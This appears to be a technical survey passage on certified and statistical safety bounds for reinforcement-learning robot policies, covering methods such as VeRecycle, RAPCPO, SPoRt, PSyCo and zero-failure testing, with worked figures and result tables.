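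VeRecycle can often save part of the guarantee without any training. It needs to know where the dynamics changed but not how. Let c be the lowest value of V anywhere in the changed area. The robot can enter that area only if V rises to at least c, which happens with probability at most 1/c. Everywhere else, V still falls as before. If the worst happens in the changed area, the success probability is still at least

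1 − 1/c,

or the old bound if that is lower. The risk of entering the changed area doesn't have to be added to the old risk, because V must climb to the lower of the two levels in either case.

In an example from the paper, a policy that takes the robot from one room to the next had a certified success probability of 88%. A change in a nearby room lowered this to 70%, which means V was at least about 3.3 throughout that room. Lutz and colleagues prove that no higher bound holds for every possible change if the policy and the certificate stay the same. For instance, the robot might get permanently stuck as soon as it enters the area, and V would then stop falling.

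If c is below 1, no part of the certificate can be saved. This happens when the change affects low-valued states on the robot's normal route. Worn wheels would usually invalidate the whole certificate because they change the dynamics everywhere, including at the start, where V is at most 1.

With a staged task, the robot can also choose another route. In the nine-room example, the spill reduced the certified probability of the original route to zero. A different route had stages certified at 88%, 84%, 75% and 62%, which multiply to about 34% for the whole route.

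Lutz and colleagues tested seven possible locations for the change. They compared VeRecycle with two ways of certifying the stages again, treating the changed room as unsafe. These are the average certified probabilities for the whole trip:

| Method | Change next to the target room | Change elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VeRecycle | 24% | 44% |
| New certificate, starting from the old one | 40% | 42% |
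| New certificate from scratch | 19% | 21% |

VeRecycle took roughly a thousandth of the time that starting from scratch took, and its bounds were higher. Its main weakness is that it depends on the quality of the original certificates. Training gives V high values at unsafe states, but V can be low in a room that the robot never enters. If the dynamics then change in that room, VeRecycle's bound has to allow for the robot easily getting there. Only two of the nine original certificates had high values in every room except the starting and target rooms. Retraining can raise V in the changed room, which explains the 40% in the second row.

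### Maximising the bound for a learned model

The methods so far require the engineer to supply the dynamics. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, learn them from data with a Bayesian neural network. Such a network has a probability distribution over its weights rather than a single value for each, so its predictions include a measure of their uncertainty.

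Their bound is for a fixed number of steps. It uses the backward recursion for safety probabilities, except that a run earns its value of 1 by reaching the goal. Since software can't compute the average over next states exactly for a Bayesian network, Wicker and colleagues divide the states into small boxes and calculate a lower bound for each box, going backwards from the last step:

1. The software draws a set of network weights and widens each weight to a small range.
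2. Interval arithmetic gives a region that contains every possible next state, for all starting states in the box, all weights in these ranges and all noise up to a certain size.
3. If every box that overlaps this region has a bound of at least v at the next time step, the software accepts the weight ranges.
4. After many draws, it adds up the probability of all accepted weights, counting overlaps once. The bound for the box is this total times v times 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables.

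The last factor is there because the noise limit in step 2 covers 99% of the noise in each variable. It makes the bound conservative on long routes. With four state variables, it lowers the bound by about 4% per step, so the certified probability for a ten-step route can't exceed 67%, however good the policy is.

To find a policy that maximises the bound, the software tries many actions for each box and time step and keeps the one with the highest value. Wicker and colleagues also train neural-network policies, one for each time step, that steer towards boxes with high bounds and away from boxes with low ones. These policies may be worse than the ones found by search, but they can handle more actions.

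In the main experiments, a simulated vehicle with two position and two velocity variables had to get past obstacles to a goal. The comparison policies learned from a reward for approaching the goal, minus a penalty for being close to obstacles. On the hardest benchmark, the policies that maximise the bound had more than four times as many certifiable states as the comparison policies, and their average guaranteed probability was more than three times as high. In one navigation task, certified probabilities were eight to nine times higher.

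These ratios compare bounds, not actual success rates. Some of the comparison policies may have been reasonably safe but hard to certify. A designer who needs a proof still benefits from the new policies, because software can check that they are safe.

The number of boxes again limits the method. With 50 intervals per variable, four variables give 6.25 million boxes. Testing 100 actions in each box takes 625 million calculations for every time step. Halving the width of the boxes multiplies the number of calculations by 16.

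The guarantee also applies only to the learned model. Wicker and colleagues state that it is valid for the particular weight distribution that training produced, which is usually an approximation. Their model draws new weights at every step, although a real floor's grip doesn't change each time the robot moves. Suppose the model gives a 10% probability that the floor is slippery, and the robot crashes only if the floor is slippery for ten steps in a row. The risk is 10% if the grip stays the same, but the calculated risk is one in ten billion because the model draws the grip again at each step.

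### Training with a bound in an unknown environment

In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) want to use a bound during training without a model of the environment. Their agent must reach a target safely with probability at least p while keeping a cost, such as energy use, as low as possible. They define a reach-avoid probability certificate as any function that gives a lower bound on a policy's success probability.

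Their certificate comes from a value function V with three rules:

- V = −M in the target, where M is a positive constant.
- V = M in the unsafe set.
- In every other state, V is the smaller of g and γ times the expected V of the next state.

Here γ is the discount factor, and g is a positive function that the designer can vary from state to state to give the agent more frequent feedback. Pan and colleagues prove that if V is negative in a state, the success probability from that state is at least −V/M.

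A run that reaches the target after T steps contributes −γᵀM to V, and no failed run makes V more negative. The bound is therefore valid but can be very weak for long tasks. With the paper's value of γ = 0.999, a policy that always succeeds after 1,000 steps has a certified success probability of only 37%.

To correct this, Pan and colleagues divide the bound by φ, the average of γᵀ over successful runs. In this example, φ is also 0.37, so the estimate rises to the correct value of 100%. They state that the corrected estimate is not a certified bound. If V and φ were exact, it would never exceed the true success probability, because −V/M is at most φ times that probability. But the algorithm has to learn both from samples. If −V/M is 0.4 and the true φ is 0.5, the corrected estimate should be 80%, but if the network predicts a φ of 0.4, the estimate is 100%.

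In states where this estimate is below p, the algorithm, RAPCPO, updates the policy only to raise the success probability. In other states, it also updates the policy to reduce the cost. If the updates for these two goals conflict, it removes the conflicting part of each.

The experiments used p = 0.5 and took at most an hour of training per task on a single graphics card. The two MuJoCo robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, had 10% random noise in their actions. The other two tasks had no noise:

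| Task | Episodes that reached the target safely | Average cost | Lowest average cost of another method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 94% | 43.2 | 56.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 80% | 42.7 | 51.4 |
| PointGoal | 78% | 61.5 | 73.6 |
| FixedWing | 88% | 36.8 | 44.2 |

Among the competing methods, Sauté RL always had the lowest cost, but it often saved energy by staying in a safe place and never reaching the target. The comparison may favour RAPCPO, because Pan and colleagues set the constrained methods' cost limit to the average minimum cost that RAPCPO had achieved.

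In practice, p behaved more like a tuning setting than a requirement, because it had little effect on the final success rate. Hopper succeeded in 94% of episodes when only 50% was required, and any p between 0.1 and 0.7 gave a high success rate. Above 0.7, the cost rose sharply and success improved little.

### Verified bounds and learned estimates

The theorem behind RAPCPO applies to the exact value function, but the trained network only approximates that function, mostly in states the agent has visited. If the network underestimates the danger of one state, every state that leads to it can also look safer than it is. The success rates in the table come from running the policies, and no verifier checked the learned bound.

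An engineer who knew the dynamics could turn such an estimate into a proof. The verifier would check that −V/M is at most 1 in the target and at most 0 in unsafe states. In every other state where −V/M is positive, the verifier would check that it is at most γ times its expected value after the next step. Because these conditions are inequalities, a network that is slightly too pessimistic can still pass.

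But the check requires the expected next value in every state, which nobody can calculate without a model. Even with a model, dividing each of Hopper's 11 state variables into ten intervals gives 100 billion cells. The proofs by Žikelić and colleagues cover every state of systems with two variables. Pan and colleagues can train much more complex robots, but they can only estimate how safe those robots are. For robots that complex, engineers can get a statistical bound by running the finished policy many times and counting its failures.

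## Estimating the violation probability from sampled runs

An engineer can bound a finished policy's violation probability by counting failures, using only the outcome of each test episode. The calculation requires no model of the robot and works for any number of state variables. It is the same whether the policy was trained with a hand-tuned penalty or under a probability constraint.

### The zero-failure rule

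Suppose the warehouse robot violates safety with probability p in each episode, independently of the other episodes. The probability that it completes N episodes without a violation is (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 1% and N = 299, this is 4.95%. An engineer who runs 299 episodes and observes no violations can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is at most 1%.

If N episodes all finish without a violation, the 95% confidence upper bound on the violation probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N. *REIN* (2026) uses the same formula to bound a language model's chance of answering correctly when none of its sampled answers was correct. With 64 samples, the bound is 4.57%.

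Strict limits take a lot of testing. To support a limit of 0.01%, the robot needs 29,956 failure-free episodes, which is 104 days of non-stop work if a delivery takes five minutes. For a 1% limit, one failure raises the required number of episodes from 299 to 473, and two raise it to 628.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, which also gave the error margins for transition probabilities, works for any number of failures. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it over intervals based on the normal distribution, which can be too narrow. After 299 episodes with no failures, the usual normal-approximation formula gives an upper bound of zero because it estimates the uncertainty from the observed failures.

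A short test also rejects many acceptable policies. A robot with a true violation probability of 0.5% meets the 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 episodes without a failure. A longer test that allows a few failures is less likely to reject it.

### A fixed policy, independent runs and an unchanged environment

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) turns this calculation into an acceptance test for policies that a vendor supplies without revealing their code. An episode fails if the agent breaks the safety limit or doesn't complete the task. Incomplete tasks count as failures because an agent could otherwise pass by ending every episode immediately. To keep the episodes independent, the test resets the simulator each time and draws a new starting state and new noise.

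Independence is harder to achieve on a physical robot. If the floor's grip changes from day to day and all 299 episodes take place on one dry day, the test contains only one sample of the grip.

The bound also applies only to the mix of situations in the test. Suppose one delivery in 500 starts in a narrow aisle where the robot always collides. The violation probability is 0.2%, so a claim of "at most 1%" is true. If the warehouse is rearranged so that one delivery in 10 starts there, the violation probability rises to 10%. A verified certificate, by contrast, holds for every starting state it covers.

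GS and colleagues look for such changes by adding noise to the robot's observations and actions. They repeat the test over a grid of noise levels and mark those where the upper bound is below the acceptable failure probability. The confidence level applies to each result separately. At 90%, the example they give, about ten of 100 noise levels could pass by luck if all 100 had a failure probability just above the acceptable one.

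### Why retuning and retesting breaks the bound

The same problem arises when an engineer tests one penalty weight after another. Suppose 20 different weights all produce policies with a true violation probability of 1%. Each policy has a 4.95% chance of passing its own test of 299 new episodes, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. If the engineer reports only a policy that passed, the 95% confidence level is wrong.

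Using the same simulated runs to tune and test a policy invalidates the estimate. If the policy collides in run 17, the engineer can adjust the penalty until that run is safe and then move on to the next failure. The final policy passes all 299 runs because the engineer selected it for passing them, so the result no longer gives a valid upper bound on its violation probability in new runs.

*Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries* (2026) therefore states its failure bound for one fixed candidate plan. For example, the drifting car's 20 successful test runs would support a 13.9% bound on the violation probability only if Hoshino and colleagues had chosen the agent before the tests.

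An engineer can avoid the problem by setting aside new episodes for a single final test. Alternatively, they can plan for 20 tests and allow each a 0.25% chance of a misleading pass. By the union bound, the total chance is then at most 5%. Each test then needs 597 new failure-free episodes instead of 299.

### What scenario theory adds

Scenario theory, a branch of optimisation, calculates how much tuning on the same data costs in simple cases. An optimiser chooses d numbers so that they satisfy a constraint for each of N random samples. If the problem is convex and always has exactly one best solution, the probability that the solution fails on a new sample exceeds ε with a chance of at most

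Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, d − 1.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. For d = 1, the sum is (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is the zero-failure rule. With two tuned numbers, a 1% bound at 95% confidence requires 473 samples, as many as an ordinary test with one failure.

The theorem doesn't cover training a neural network, because that problem isn't convex. Even if it did, a network with 131,000 weights would need more than 13 million episodes to bound the violation probability at 1%.

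### SPoRt: carrying a bound over to a new policy

Retraining normally makes an old test useless, because its bound belongs to the old policy. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, extend the bound to new policies that stay close to the old one. SPoRt stands for "safe policy ratio", and it works in three steps:

1. The engineer runs a reasonably safe base policy many times and calculates an upper bound ε_base on its violation probability.
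2. The engineer chooses a ratio limit α of at least 1. In every state, the new task policy may make any action at most α times as likely as the base policy does.
3. The violation probability of the task policy is then at most ε_base × αᵀ, where T is the number of actions in an episode.

For the first step, Cloete and colleagues use scenario theory with d = 1. They give each run a score that is negative if the run is unsafe, and set the single tuned number to the lowest score. This gives the zero-failure rule again, and a related theorem covers cases where some runs are unsafe.

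Like the policy-gradient formula, the third step uses the fact that an episode's probability depends on the policy only through its T action probabilities. Each of these grows by a factor of at most α, so every unsafe episode becomes at most αᵀ times as likely. The violation probability, which is the sum over all unsafe episodes, therefore also grows by a factor of at most αᵀ. This bound doesn't require knowing the transition probabilities, as long as they stay the same.

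The two-route robot shows why the bound is loose. Suppose the base policy takes the short route in 20% of episodes, giving an overall risk of 1.8%. With α = 1.25, the task policy may take it in 25% of episodes, which raises the true risk to 2%. The bound is 1.8% × 1.25 = 2.25%, because it allows both routes to become more likely at once, which is impossible since their probabilities add up to 100%.

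With more steps, this excess compounds. The table assumes a base bound of 0.1%:

| Actions in an episode | Bound with α = 1.05 | Largest α that keeps the bound at 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.16% | 1.26 |
| 50 | 1.1% | 1.047 |
| 100 | 13% | 1.023 |
| 500 | No useful bound | 1.005 |

The method's main advantage is that one test covers every policy within the ratio limit. If the base bound is correct, all the new bounds are correct too, so the engineer can retrain repeatedly without new tests.

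### Projected PPO

To enforce the ratio limit, Cloete and colleagues assume that both policies choose actions from normal distributions. At each step, software replaces the task policy's distribution with the nearest one (in KL divergence) that respects the limit. For a single action variable, the largest ratio between the new and the base distribution is

(σ_base/σ) × exp[(μ − μ_base)² / (2(σ_base² − σ²))],

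where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. The formula requires σ to be smaller than σ_base. A wider distribution would make extreme actions far more likely than they were before, with no limit on the ratio.

With α = 1.1, the mean can move by at most 9% of the base policy's standard deviation, yet this α multiplies the violation bound by 7.4 over 21 steps. The mean can move further if the base policy varies its actions more, but it can't move at all if the base policy always chooses the same action.

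Projected PPO trains a task policy under this limit. The agent always acts with the replacement distribution, so the bound also holds during training. PPO's usual limit on each update compares the new network with the distribution that collected the data, which keeps the network from drifting far outside the permitted set.

### Theoretical bounds and test results

The experiments used a Safety Gymnasium task in which a small robot had to reach a goal within a time limit and avoid one hazard. To keep T small, Cloete and colleagues made the robot act less often and cut the time limit from 100 steps to 21. They ran the base policy about 10,000 times and obtained an upper bound of 0.9% on the violation probability, with a one-in-ten-million chance of error. A bound of this size corresponds to roughly 45 failures in those runs.

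They chose the time limit by comparing different lengths on the same recorded runs, which is a form of tuning on test data. But there were at most 100 lengths to choose from, so by the union bound the chance of error rises to at most one in 100,000.

They then tested each task policy for 1,000 episodes. One type had learned to drive straight to the goal, ignoring the hazard, and the software limited its actions only after training. The other type had learned with Projected PPO.

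| α | Theoretical bound | Bound from 1,000 test episodes | Average steps to the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (base policy) | 0.9% | about 2.5% | 14.0 |
| 1.12 | about 10% | about 2.5% | 13.7 |
| 1.25 | 100% | about 2.5% | Not reported |
| 100, Projected PPO | None | about 2.5% | 12.0 |
| 100, limited only afterwards | None | Much higher | 11.3 |

The 2.5% is an upper bound, not the observed violation rate. If Cloete and colleagues used the same confidence level as for the base policy, this bound corresponds to three or four failures in 1,000 episodes. It exceeds the base policy's 0.9% even where the two policies are identical, because it was estimated from a tenth of the data. The theoretical bound is therefore tighter up to about α = 1.05.

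Testing the finished policy gives a much tighter bound than the theoretical one. An engineer who accepted a theoretical bound of 10% would gain only 2% in speed, while Projected PPO at α = 100 gained 14% with no visible loss of safety. Cloete and colleagues call their theoretical bound very conservative and recommend the method for short episodes.

They also acknowledge that the base policy caused violations while it was learning. The guarantee therefore starts only once a tested base policy exists.

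### PSyCo: confidence as a training signal

*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* presents PSyCo (Policy Synthesis under probabilistic Constraints), in which the designer specifies a required safety probability and a required confidence that the policy meets it. PSyCo estimates this confidence by Bayesian model checking. It starts by treating all safety probabilities from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After s safe and v unsafe episodes, their plausibility follows a Beta(s + 1, v + 1) distribution, and the confidence is the share of this distribution above the required probability.

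After s episodes with no failures, the confidence that the policy is at least 99% safe is 1 − 0.99ˢ⁺¹. This reaches 95% after 298 episodes, one fewer than the zero-failure rule requires. The Bayesian figure also depends on the initial assumption, so a designer with good reason to distrust the policy should start from a less favourable one.

PSyCo's training algorithm, Safe Neural Evolutionary Strategies (SNES), tries 20 slightly altered copies of the network in each round. It moves the weights towards the copies with higher rewards and lower costs. The reward has a weight of

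w = max(0, confidence − required confidence) / (1 − required confidence),

and the cost has a weight of 1 − w. With a required confidence of 98%, the algorithm considers only cost until the confidence exceeds 98%. At 99%, the two weights are equal. The designer thus doesn't have to choose a penalty weight.

The confidence calculated during training can be misleading because SNES keeps adding to the same counts while the policy changes. If the first 30,000 episodes are 95% safe and the next 30,000 only 76% safe, the overall share is 85.5%. The calculated confidence of meeting an 85% requirement would then be more than 99.9%, although the current policy fails it. The paper warns about this effect and checks policies separately, with their weights frozen.

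These separate checks continue until the confidence is high enough to accept or reject the policy, or until the maximum number of episodes is reached. For a requirement of 85% safety and 98% confidence, 24 safe episodes in a row are enough to accept it. However, checking repeatedly gives a policy several chances to pass. A policy just short of 85% safe has about a 3% chance of passing within its first 36 episodes, which exceeds the intended 2% error rate. Fixing the number of episodes in advance would allow an ordinary confidence bound.

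The experiments used two small simulated tasks, with five training runs each:

| Task | Required safety probability | Training episodes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow a randomly moving particle without getting too close | 85% | 60,000 | Slightly above the requirement on average, but some policies could still fail it |
| Reach a corner of a 5-by-5 grid while avoiding a moving obstacle | 90% | 20,000 | Well above the requirement |

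Every 1,000 training episodes, the software checked the frozen policy on up to 1,000 further episodes. An episode counted as safe if it had at most a fixed number of collisions, either one or four. In the particle task, a version of SNES that used the observed share of safe episodes instead of the confidence was safer than necessary and earned less reward. The grid task was easier because the fastest policy also had the least time to collide.

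### Finding new training scenarios

A test can also show where a policy needs more training. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) first train a policy with ordinary PPO and record 1,000 runs. They also train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each camera image into a few numbers and can turn such numbers back into an image.

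In this compressed space, their software fits two linear boundaries to the recorded runs. One encloses a small region that seems safe under a strict standard, and the other encloses a larger region that seems safe under a looser one. A second training phase concentrates on the states between the two boundaries, which are "tentatively unsafe". If the simulator is flexible, the agent can start in these states. Otherwise, the software selects ordinary starting states that led to similar situations in earlier runs.

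The boundaries resemble the certificates from the previous section, but no verifier checks them in every state. The guarantees are statistical and assume that the recorded runs are typical of later use. All permitted starting states must also be safe.

Prashant and Easwaran report a lower and an upper bound on the violation probability, each for a stated error chance of 0.1%. Each training phase lasted 100,000 episodes:

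| Second training phase | Ant, a four-legged robot | CartPole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 11–41% | 21–48% |
| Scenarios between the boundaries | 9–18% | 10–15% |
| More ordinary PPO | 20–45% | 21–43% |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 9–24% | 10–19% |

The new scenarios led to the narrowest ranges. Curriculum adversarial training, which deliberately disturbs the agent, came close on CartPole and earned slightly more reward on Ant.

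The exact bounds should be treated with caution, because the paper's short formula gives an upper bound that is too low. With two tuned numbers and no failures in 1,000 runs, it gives 0.47%, whereas the scenario theorem behind it requires 0.92% for the same confidence. A bound of 0.47% has about a 5% chance of being wrong, instead of 0.1%. The formula also always gives a value above the observed failure rate, so it is unclear how it can supply a lower bound.

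Choosing difficult scenarios for training does not invalidate a later test, as long as the test uses new runs with the usual mix of starting states. If the test also used the difficult scenarios, its failure rate would not describe normal operation.

### How much data each bound needs

These figures come from different tasks and confidence levels, so they do not rank the methods:

| Method | Runs used for the bound | Stated confidence | Upper bound or permitted violation probability |
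| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-failure test | 299 | 95% | 1% |
| SPoRt, base policy | About 10,000 | 99.99999% | 0.9% |
| SPoRt, task policy with α = 1.12 | No additional runs | 99.99999% | About 10% |
| PSyCo, particle task | Up to 1,000 per check | 98% | 15% |
| Scenario generation, CartPole | 1,000 | 99.9% | 15% |

A direct count of 1,000 runs could support a much lower limit than 15%. With no failures, the bound at 99.9% confidence would be 0.7%, and it would reach 15% only after about 115 failures. Both PSyCo and the scenario method would therefore need safer policies as well as more data to support a strict limit. SPoRt's theoretical bound is most useful before the new policy has run, because failures can't yet be counted.
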